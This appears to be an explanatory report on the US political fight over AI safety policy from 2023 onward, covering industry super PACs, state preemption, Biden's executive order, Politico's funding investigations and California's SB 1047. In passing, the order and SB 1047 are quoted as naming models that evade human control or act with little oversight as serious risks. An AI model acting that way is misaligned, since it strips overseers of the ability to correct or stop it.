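# The political opposition to AI safety influence in the United States, 2023 to 2026

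## Who the two sides are and what would count as backlash

Since 2023, people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have had visible influence on American policy. They have advised legislators, backed state bills and paid for research and campaigns. In the same years, an opposition formed among technology investors, AI companies, Republican officials and some researchers. Its members fought state bills to regulate the most capable AI systems, asked Congress in 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws, welcomed an executive order against such laws that December, and spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections. People in both camps disagree about whether the safety advocates' success provoked this opposition or most of it would have happened anyway.

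### The two camps

Safety advocates are people and groups who seek policy to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as systems that help with biological weapons or escape human control. They include academic researchers, nonprofits, foundations and some employees of AI companies. Much of their money comes from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. They usually focus on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which laws often define by the amount of computation used to train them. Opponents often call safety advocates "doomers", a hostile label for people who think AI may cause human extinction or a comparable disaster.

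The accelerationists are the most extreme members of the other camp. They want AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) treats them as one end of a range of opinion in Silicon Valley, and many people who oppose safety bills hold more moderate views. Open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to download and modify, fear rules that would make them responsible for what strangers do with their work. Many Republicans object on principle to regulating a young industry. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, told Politico in 2024 that licenses for frontier AI were "the wrong path" (*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*). He granted that AI could do serious harm, but not through "an army of evil robots".

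The investors have the most money and are the most clearly organized. Their political committee, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with a plan to spend more than $100 million on the midterms. Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C* lists its backers as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the search company Perplexity, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who sponsored a frontier safety bill. An AFP story in Space Daily describes the group's mission as fighting AI safety advocates. But when Lonsdale defended the group on television, he blamed "crazy populists", a phrase that fits critics of data centers and layoffs at least as well as it fits researchers worried about extinction.

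Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Such committees date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision permitted unlimited corporate and union spending on elections and a later case, *SpeechNow*, applied the same reasoning to committees that only spend independently. According to the Federal Election Commission's guide *Registering as a Super PAC*, individuals, companies and unions may all give without limit. The committee may buy advertisements that urge voters to elect or defeat a named candidate, but it may not give candidates money, goods or services, or coordinate its spending with them. Political Law Briefing (2026), a law-firm guide, adds that it may not fund party committees either. Donors' names are public, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* points out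 that a donor may be another organization, and the original source of its money can stay hidden.

The two camps do not divide neatly by company. Quartz describes OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as raising campaign money on opposing sides, together with their investors and allied groups. But people at the same firm can also fund opposing sides. Brockman helps pay for the campaign against safety bills, while the commentator Anton Leicht expects sympathetic employees of AI developers to donate large sums to the safety side. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht calls the two sides "safetyists" and "accelerationists", convenient labels that hide how many companies contain both.

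Everyone involved has something to gain. Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in AI start-ups, whose costs rise with each new rule. OpenAI and Anthropic sell frontier models, so laws on those models apply to them directly, and either company could profit from a rule that burdens its competitors more. Advocacy groups depend on donors who share their fears, and their access and budgets grow when officials take those fears seriously. Industry spends more than advocacy groups on ordinary lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026) put spending on AI lobbying at a record $130 million in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet among the big spenders, and reported new highs for both OpenAI and Anthropic early in 2026. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that Politico's coverage treated industry lobbying as business as usual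 and safety philanthropy as possibly nefarious. The complaint comes from someone with a stake in the dispute, but it is fair to ask that the same test apply to both kinds of money.

### Safety policy and other AI policy

Most American AI law does not address catastrophic risk. The usual example is Colorado's 2024 law on "algorithmic discrimination", which deals with bias in systems that businesses and government bodies use for important decisions, such as hiring, education and banking (The Regulatory Review, *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations*, 2026). Other laws protect children who talk to chatbots, restrict the use of personal data, or respond to fears about jobs. Campaigners on these subjects are not safety advocates in the sense used here, although they also speak of making AI safe.

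California's SB 53 is aimed at catastrophic risk and applies to developers of frontier models. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) summarizes it as requiring them to write safety protocols of a kind that every frontier developer already writes and publishes. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, is similar. So a bank that uses software to screen loan applicants has reason to care about Colorado's law but almost none to care about SB 53. A company that trains frontier models may have the opposite priorities.

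The opposition often attacked the two families together. A draft of the December 2025 order leaked that November, and Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, compared it with the version President Trump signed. The draft criticized both Colorado's law and SB 53, dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation, and blamed the laws on people pursuing "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The signed order dropped all of that except the criticism of Colorado. The official text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), objects to a patchwork of 50 regimes, to laws that put "ideological bias" into models, and to states regulating beyond their borders. The patchwork complaint applies to any state law, including laws like SB 53 to which the bias complaint cannot apply.

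Officials did separate the subjects when it suited them. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, promised to leave children's protections alone ("Kid safety, we're going to protect"), as LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* reports. The order also tells its drafters not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, data centers or a state's own use of AI, but it doesn't exempt frontier safety laws. The categories partly overlap, and Bullock warns that legislators could rewrite many disputed laws as child-safety laws.

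Child-safety groups, labor unions and populists have sided with AI safety advocates against federal efforts to override state AI laws, but for their own reasons. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that most of them would never accept a deal that gave up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on AI safety. Safety advocates may therefore have little to do with an AI industry defeat in Congress, and an industry campaign against "AI regulation" may be aimed at other groups.

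### Who may regulate AI

States can legislate on AI under the police power, their general authority to protect health, safety and welfare. By December 2025, dozens of states had enacted more than 100 AI statutes and regulations, according to the law firm Lowenstein's *Executive Order Establishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

Congress can override these laws through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, describes its forms. In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law. Without such language, courts may still infer preemption if federal rules fill a whole field, as the Supreme Court has held for nuclear safety. They may also infer it if nobody could obey both sets of rules,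 or if the state law obstructs what Congress meant to achieve. Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not intend to displace the states' police powers, but the Supreme Court has applied that presumption unevenly. The moratorium, a 2025 proposal in Congress to bar states from enforcing AI laws for a period of years, was an attempt to use this power.

The arguments about preemption are much older than the dispute over AI. Firms that sell across the country prefer one rule to fifty, and their lawyers add that federal agencies have more expertise. Defenders of state law answer that states can try different policies and that citizens can more easily hold a state government to account. In 1999 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the Supreme Court, in a case about car safety, that state courts were badly placed to set national standards. A carmaker might also ask for a single federal rule, so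 an AI company's request for one is, on its own, poor evidence of hostility to safety advocates.

Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, directs federal agencies to act against state AI laws. The law firm Steptoe's *Executive Order on AI* describes such an order as an instruction to the executive branch, which cannot displace a state law by itself. The order directs the attorney general to sue states and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that have them. It also asks the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to consider federal standards or policies that could override state ones. These measures depend on a judge who agrees, an agency with the necessary authority from Congress, or a state that prefers the grant to its law. Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025) reported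 that lawmakers who wrote state AI bills were unimpressed the day after the order. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, called the plan "absurd".

Courts can also strike down a state law when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Under the "dormant" commerce clause, a doctrine that judges derive from Congress's power over interstate trade, states may not favor their own businesses over those of other states. Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that some state AI laws violate this doctrine because they burden the national market and bring little safety in return. The argument relies on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court said that a law may fall if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Bullock thinks the argument is weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court mostly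 confined the doctrine to deliberate discrimination against outsiders and left legislatures to make judgments such as whether a safety law's benefits justify its burdens. *Pike* itself singled out safety as a traditional area of state regulation. LawAI is sympathetic to laws like SB 53, but Bullock's reading of the two cases does not depend on that sympathy.

The federal government also has an office for testing advanced models, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

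### Countermobilization, backlash and capture

Countermobilization is organized political action against another group's gains or expected gains. Backlash covers only opposition caused by a group's gains, which would have been absent or weaker without them. A super PAC's attack on the sponsor of a safety bill is clearly countermobilization. Calling the attack backlash implies a claim about what the PAC's donors would have done if the safety advocates had made no gains.

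Suppose that in February a group of investors decides to form a $50 million political committee because a bill on biased hiring software threatens companies they own. In May the state passes a different bill, a frontier safety law, and in June the investors announce that the committee will try to defeat the legislators who voted for it. Newspapers call this a backlash, but the safety law only affected which legislators the investors targeted. If it had failed, they would have spent the same money on other races.

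*Strange Bedfellows* (Dorf and Tarrow 2014) summarizes three conditions under which earlier research on social movements expects a countermovement to appear: the first movement shows signs of success, some part of the population feels threatened by it, and influential allies are available. All three fit AI policy after 2023, but they would also fit an industry that resists every regulation it meets. Opposition can also come before a movement's gains and even help bring them about. From interviews with ten leading gay-rights advocates, Dorf and Tarrow argue that religious conservatives campaigned against same-sex marriage in the 1990s before there was any realistic prospect of it, which they call "anticipatory countermobilization", and that the bans these conservatives won pushed a reluctant gay-rights movement to fight for it.

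*Elite Mobilization* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) defines backlash more strictly, as a large, negative and lasting shift in public opinion. Organizing by leaders who were opposed all along does not count. The paper tests this on a famous example, the 2010 vote in which Iowans removed three judges who had legalized same-sex marriage. Campaign contributions and voting patterns fitted a drive by existing opponents better than a shift in public opinion. By this standard a committee funded by a few investors could never be backlash, which seems too narrow for a dispute conducted largely among elites. The distinction between new opponents and existing opponents with a new reason to organize is still useful. *Conceptualising backlash politics* (Zürn and Alter, 2020) instead looks for a wish to return to an earlier state of affairs, extraordinary goals and tactics, and a place in mainstream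 debate. A movement could meet all three criteria without having arisen in response to anyone else's gains.

Opponents most often accuse safety advocates and Anthropic of regulatory capture, the use of regulation to serve a regulated firm or industry instead of the public. *What Is Regulatory Capture?* in The New Rambler Review reproduces a fuller academic definition by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss. It requires that regulation be repeatedly or consistently turned away from the public interest, that it favor the industry, and that the industry bring this about on purpose. This definition isn't limited to new rules, so a company that has a useful rule gutted for its own benefit could also be guilty of capture.

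Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people allege capture far more often than they show it. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new federal railroad commission, because he expected the commission to adopt the railroads' views over time. Writers have long quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it proves only that Olney expected it. An AI company's support for a safety law is similar evidence. It may reveal a motive, but it doesn't show that the law serves the company at the public's expense. Carpenter and Moss also observe that people who casually allege capture tend to demand that the regulation be scrapped, when it might be possible to repair it.

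There are four competing explanations for the opposition. The first is that safety advocates' gains alarmed people who would otherwise have stayed quiet or done less. The second is that AI companies and their investors resist costly rules as any industry does, whoever proposes them. The third is that the Republican return to power and the rivalry with China made deregulation a matter of party loyalty and national strength. The fourth is that the opposition was reacting mainly to other kinds of AI regulation, especially laws on bias, and safety policy got caught up in that dispute.

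## 2023: safety advocates gain a hearing and the first opposition forms

Safety advocates got one of their first big openings in Washington on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government combine licensing and testing for AI models above some threshold of capability. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, IBM's witness instead asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone. The law firm Pillsbury listed Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, among the supporters of a new federal AI agency, along with the Democratic senators Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker. By the autumn, Josh Hawley, another Republican, had joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in proposing a framework that included licenses.

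Two weeks after the hearing, on May 30, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the prize-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. The statement proposed no policy, but it made it hard to claim that only people outside the industry held this fear.

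In September Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, began holding AI Insight Forums, where senators met executives and researchers in sessions closed to the press and the public. Skeptics of AI regulation also attended. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz and by then the best-known critic of AI regulation, as someone Schumer listened to and a star guest at the October 24 forum.

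### Biden's order of October 30

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30. Much of it concerned AI policy other than dangerous capabilities. The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets out eight principles, which include support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. Section 4 contains the rules on dangerous capabilities, many of which concern "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers learned in training). They must also be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to become good at them. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and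 evading human control. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards.

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing such models or intended to. A company had to disclose its training plans, who held the finished parameters, how it protected the training and the parameters from attackers, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for ways to make a model do harm. Until Commerce set a technical definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

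Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision usual in training, so a cluster of that size needed about 100,000 chips, and very few organizations could consider building one. At full capacity, it would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

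Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defense. He argued in the order that the government needed the reports to verify a continuous supply of safe and reliable AI. The act let him impose the rule without a vote in Congress, but the next president could also cancel it without one, as Trump did in January 2025. Companies had to report information but did not need permission to train or release anything, so the order stopped well short of what Altman had proposed in May.

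### Politico's investigations

Politico had already begun to examine who was paying for the safety advocates' access. On October 13, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) traced the money of Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 the foundation set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology specialists in government. By October 2023 Horizon had fellows working on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Schumer's three main partners on AI legislation. The Horizon fellow in Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, at think tanks, and for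 two congressional committees involved in writing AI rules.

The foundation also paid for research that officials relied on. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, received $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI risk and $10 million in May for biosecurity. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis 2023) put Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI risk above $330 million and found several new advocacy groups with roots in effective altruism. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro 2023) reported that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022 alone. The two figures are not directly comparable, because most of the foundation's money went to research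 over several years.

The same people had links to AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. One of the foundation's program officers sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Jason Matheny, who ran RAND, was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest, saying the AI industry was in effect placing staff in Congress to write its own rules. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought Congress would give AI its attention only once and waste it on "speculative science fiction". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected licenses to entrench the leading companies. Both academics wanted Congress to deal with harms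 such as bias and misinformation, and feared that talk of extinction would crowd these out. The early opposition to safety advocates therefore included people outside industry who wanted more regulation of AI companies.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He would not say how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the foundation had taken no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, and called the idea of a financial motive "misguided". Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic shares back into philanthropy. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said RAND's rules prevented funders from influencing its findings, and that analysts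 could study catastrophic risks and current harms at the same time.

In August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote in a web document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, which complicates the reply about screening. But the document also said the program valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so it suggests a preference more than a test of belief.

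Lazzaro called the influence covert, which is only partly fair. Bordelon found many of the placements on Horizon's own website, and a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such salaries. Other donors had done similar things. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, indirectly paid White House science staff. An email from April 2023 is better evidence of secrecy. In it, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, circulated a licensing plan that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet, and RAND explained that the plan was not final.

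In mid-December Politico reported that RAND had also helped write Biden's order. According to a Senate Commerce Committee letter (2024) to Matheny from Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, the report said that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, while a RAND spokesperson spoke of initial recommendations for some provisions. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (2023) interviewed Bordelon about a recorded staff meeting at which some RAND employees raised concerns about the organization's AI work. Bordelon did not think it unusual for a think tank to advise the White House. He was more troubled by the ties to an ideological movement, though he added that even critics considered most of its members sincere.

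Nobody denied the grants, the placements, the personal ties to Anthropic or RAND's contribution to the order. People disagreed about whether the money had changed anyone's advice and whether the companies stood to gain. Cruz wrote in his letter that the order adopted all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate panel in September 2023, but this doesn't show who persuaded whom. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in Biden's White House before they joined RAND. Bruce Reed, the aide in charge of the White House's AI strategy, had his own reasons to worry about AI. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* describes him in the spring of 2023 hosting the technology critic Tristan Harris and wondering whether Americans were alarmed enough.

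Cruz also used Politico's findings, but his letter describes the reporting rule, "woke" safety standards and the policing of misinformation on social media as parts of one plan to control speech, which would also protect established AI companies. Raji and Venkatasubramanian had complained that safety advocates were drawing attention away from bias, whereas Cruz treated safety and bias as a single cause.

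### "Doomers" and accelerationists

Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay of nearly 7,000 words, on June 6, a week after the extinction statement. It argued that AI would improve almost everything people care about and that the free market should decide its future. It also used the economists' story of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which profiteers and sincere moralists support the same rule. Later that month, he said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

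This is good evidence of backlash, because a leading opponent said that the advocates' progress had moved him to act. But it explains only why he wrote an essay. His firm was already fighting regulation elsewhere, and it had reasons to spend on elections besides the dispute over extinction. By December 2023, a group of super PACs backed by Andreessen Horowitz and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had raised $78 million to help candidates friendly to cryptocurrency, according to the newsletter in which Schreckinger interviewed Bordelon.

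His second essay, the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 16, attacked regulation of technology in general. Gizmodo described it as part of a wider movement to remove restraints on technological development. The name "effective accelerationism", or "e/acc", is a play on effective altruism. Members of the movement agree with many safety advocates that AI will transform the world, but they expect the result to be good. Bordelon told Schreckinger that he did not know how much money was behind them. He also said that many AI researchers expected neither salvation nor disaster, and that this view attracted little funding or attention.

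Accelerationists called people who wanted to slow AI "decels", and "doomer" spread into the press. Early in 2024 The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* attacked the reported appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to the new AI Safety Institute. The article gave his estimate as a "50/50" chance that AI would wipe out humanity. A social media post reproduced in the article made the narrower claim that the chance of "doom" is 50% once AI systems reach human-level intelligence. The post also credited Christiano with inventing a method that OpenAI uses to train its models.

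Andreessen argues in the manifesto that slowing AI is immoral because AI could speed up medicine, and a delay would mean the deaths of patients whom earlier progress would have saved. He calls such deaths "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and what he made of the lives that AI might end. 404 Media accused him of attacking a straw man, which was not entirely right, since an open letter in March 2023 had asked developers to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months.

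The safety advocates' answer, which follows from the extinction statement, is that a delay may cause deaths but a catastrophe could cause far more. Suppose a one-year delay would cause a million deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction that year by more than one in 8,000. This supports the advocates' case only if the danger is real and a delay would reduce it. Andreessen denied that AI would destroy the world, and the extinction statement gave no probability. His argument against delay also has little force against Biden's reporting rule, which did not require anyone to wait.

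### Licensing and open-source models

Open-source developers objected for more practical reasons. A large company can pay for the tests, security and lawyers a license requires more easily than a start-up or a university can. Developers cannot recall a model once they have published it, so a license that required control over its later use would effectively ban open release. Alstott's plan was meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems, and open-source developers could reasonably assume this included theirs.

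Levine argued the opposite, that rules for frontier models would burden companies like OpenAI and Anthropic but not smaller developers, because the smaller developers' systems are less dangerous. This is plausible for a threshold as high as the one in Biden's order. But Altman had proposed a capability threshold without giving a number, and as chips improve, more developers can reach any fixed amount of computation. Venkatasubramanian expected any limit on who may work on "risky" AI to favor the current leaders.

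The companies' positions did not fit the capture theory. Altman asked for licenses, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed them in June 2023 because they looked like "picking winners". Some competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic rejected the safety advocates' fears without favoring open release. Cohere and AI21 Labs told VentureBeat that they kept their models' parameters secret for business reasons. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst said he did not consider language models an existential threat and criticized effective altruism as a philosophy that could justify amassing great wealth.

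### The OpenAI board and the safety institute's grants

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he returned within days. The board's only public explanation was that he had not been consistently candid with it. Press reports mentioned safety concerns, and VentureBeat noted that all the outside board members had connections to effective altruism. Critics of the movement saw this as a case of its adherents nearly wrecking a leading AI company.

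Cruz later used the same board to argue almost the opposite. As evidence that RAND was close to OpenAI, his letter cited Tasha McCauley, a RAND scientist and supporter of effective altruism who had sat on the board. But McCauley had helped to fire Altman, and left the board after the attempt to remove him failed, so she is a poor example of someone serving the company's commercial interests. The episode counts against the claim that the movement was only a front for industry, whatever it implies about the board's judgment.

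The movement's reputation had also become a problem for the AI Safety Institute, the government's new testing office. The Biden administration had announced the institute in November as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On December 14, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST about the institute's plans to fund outside research. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) quotes their complaint that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not faced enough expert criticism. The members also asked for a briefing on how NIST would award the money. VentureBeat reported that Congress was particularly worried about a possible partnership with RAND.

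The signatories were not trying to close the institute. In February 2024 three of them joined a House request for an additional $10 million, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who thought licensing frontier AI was the wrong path, was one of the request's two leaders. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) reported that four senators, two from each party, had asked for $10 million to set up the institute in January. Three of the senators, Heinrich, Rounds and Young, had Horizon fellows in their offices, so a suspicious reader could see the network's influence in their request. But the House Science Committee had a Horizon fellow too, and its leaders had still written the critical letter.

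## 2024 to early 2025: California's SB 1047, the election and the repeal of Biden's order

Safety advocates had won reporting rules in Washington but no statute. In 2024 they came closest to a statute in California, where Democratic state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

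The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed the bill's sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which was behind the 2023 extinction statement and had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. Encode Justice, a youth organization, started in 2020 by opposing a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. Economic Security California Action works mainly on guaranteed income and corporate power. Critics noticed that Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, had co-founded a company that tests AI models and might profit from mandatory audits. He gave up his shares in July.

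### What the final text required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order, if the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the computation thresholds. The dollar thresholds would rise with inflation, and only the legislature could change them otherwise.

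The bill would have required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before training a model. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down, but the developer could choose the details. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. It would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

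Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, and other similarly serious harms. Harm did not count if it resulted from a model merely repeating information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

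The shutdown duty required developers to be able to stop training a covered model and switch off every copy they controlled. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking the safety rules, though employees could ask a court to protect them from retaliation for whistleblowing. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could be fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model whose training computation cost $200 million, those limits would be $20 million and $60 million. The attorney general could also seek an injunction, or court order, against any violation, and Anthropic objected to this power because it did not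 depend on harm. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) states that the attorney general could sue only once harm had occurred or was imminent, which is true of the fines but not of injunctions.

### The campaign against the bill

Andreessen Horowitz campaigned hardest against the bill. In June 2024, in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, urged founders and engineers to call their Assembly members. Midha said that start-ups felt blindsided and that the bill was "blatant regulatory capture", and wanted "zero liability at the model layer", with the law aimed at people who misuse models. In a letter to Wiener on August 2, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said that it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers.

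The start-up incubator Y Combinator organized a letter against SB 1047 that about 140 AI start-ups signed, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. Meta and Google also wrote to legislators. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported Google's warning that California would become one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) predicted that the bill would harm the state's economy.

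OpenAI came out against SB 1047 late, in a letter on August 21. OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of safe frontier models but argued that weapons risks were a national security matter for federal agencies. It was willing to leave deepfakes and bias in hiring to the states. Altman had asked Congress for licenses fifteen months earlier, so the letter was consistent with his preference for federal rules. But Congress was not close to passing any, so in practice OpenAI was asking for no binding rules on frontier models for the time being.

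Academics were divided over the bill. Hinton and Bengio endorsed it, while Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, and a group of Caltech researchers opposed it. Li had founded a start-up whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz.

Several California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, some for reasons the investors didn't share. Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained that it dealt with hypothetical catastrophes and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. Her complaint resembles what Raji and Venkatasubramanian had said in 2023. She also thought the science of testing models was too immature to support legal duties. Eight House Democrats wrote to Newsom on August 15, and the former speaker Nancy Pelosi then called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi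 latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). The alliance against SB 1047 included both people who wanted more regulation of AI's present harms and investors who didn't want developers to bear any of the liability.

The charge of regulatory capture fits the evidence badly, because Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the few companies large enough for the bill to cover, and all three opposed it. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) argued more carefully that if a state board regulates only a few large companies, those companies may come to influence the board. The final text barred board members from having a financial interest in a company they regulated, which would have reduced this risk but not removed it.

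### Jail, start-ups and open models

Y Combinator's letter contained the campaign's most alarming claim, that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill at that time required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury requires knowingly making a false statement. Wiener (2024) replied to the two firms on July 1 that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury", and Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer conceded a month later that Wiener was "generally correct" about the need for purposeful conduct.

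The lawyer's remaining argument was better, because executives would have had to swear to estimates of risks that nobody knew how to measure, and fear of a hostile prosecutor might have made them cautious. In *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, the education company DeepLearning.AI asked how a team could declare under oath which harms a model might cause when leading researchers did not know. The legislature removed the perjury clause in August, so the claim about jail had no basis in the text of the bill that reached Newsom.

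Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill would reach start-ups, because many of them raise more than $100 million. The firm confused a company's total funding with the cost of computing for one model. It also wrote in its letter that at least three existing models exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning an already covered model, and the models named in the letter, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, were trained from scratch with less than 10^26 operations. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had reached 10^26.

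The firm had a stronger argument about the future. It cited an estimate that the computation used for training was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer who used 3 × 10^25 operations in one model would pass 10^26 in about ten months. Under the final text, though, the new model would also have to cost more than $100 million to be covered, and cheaper computing would keep small companies exempt even as their models grew. The June version had no such minimum cost for fine-tuning, so the firm could reasonably complain that the cost test did not protect everyone.

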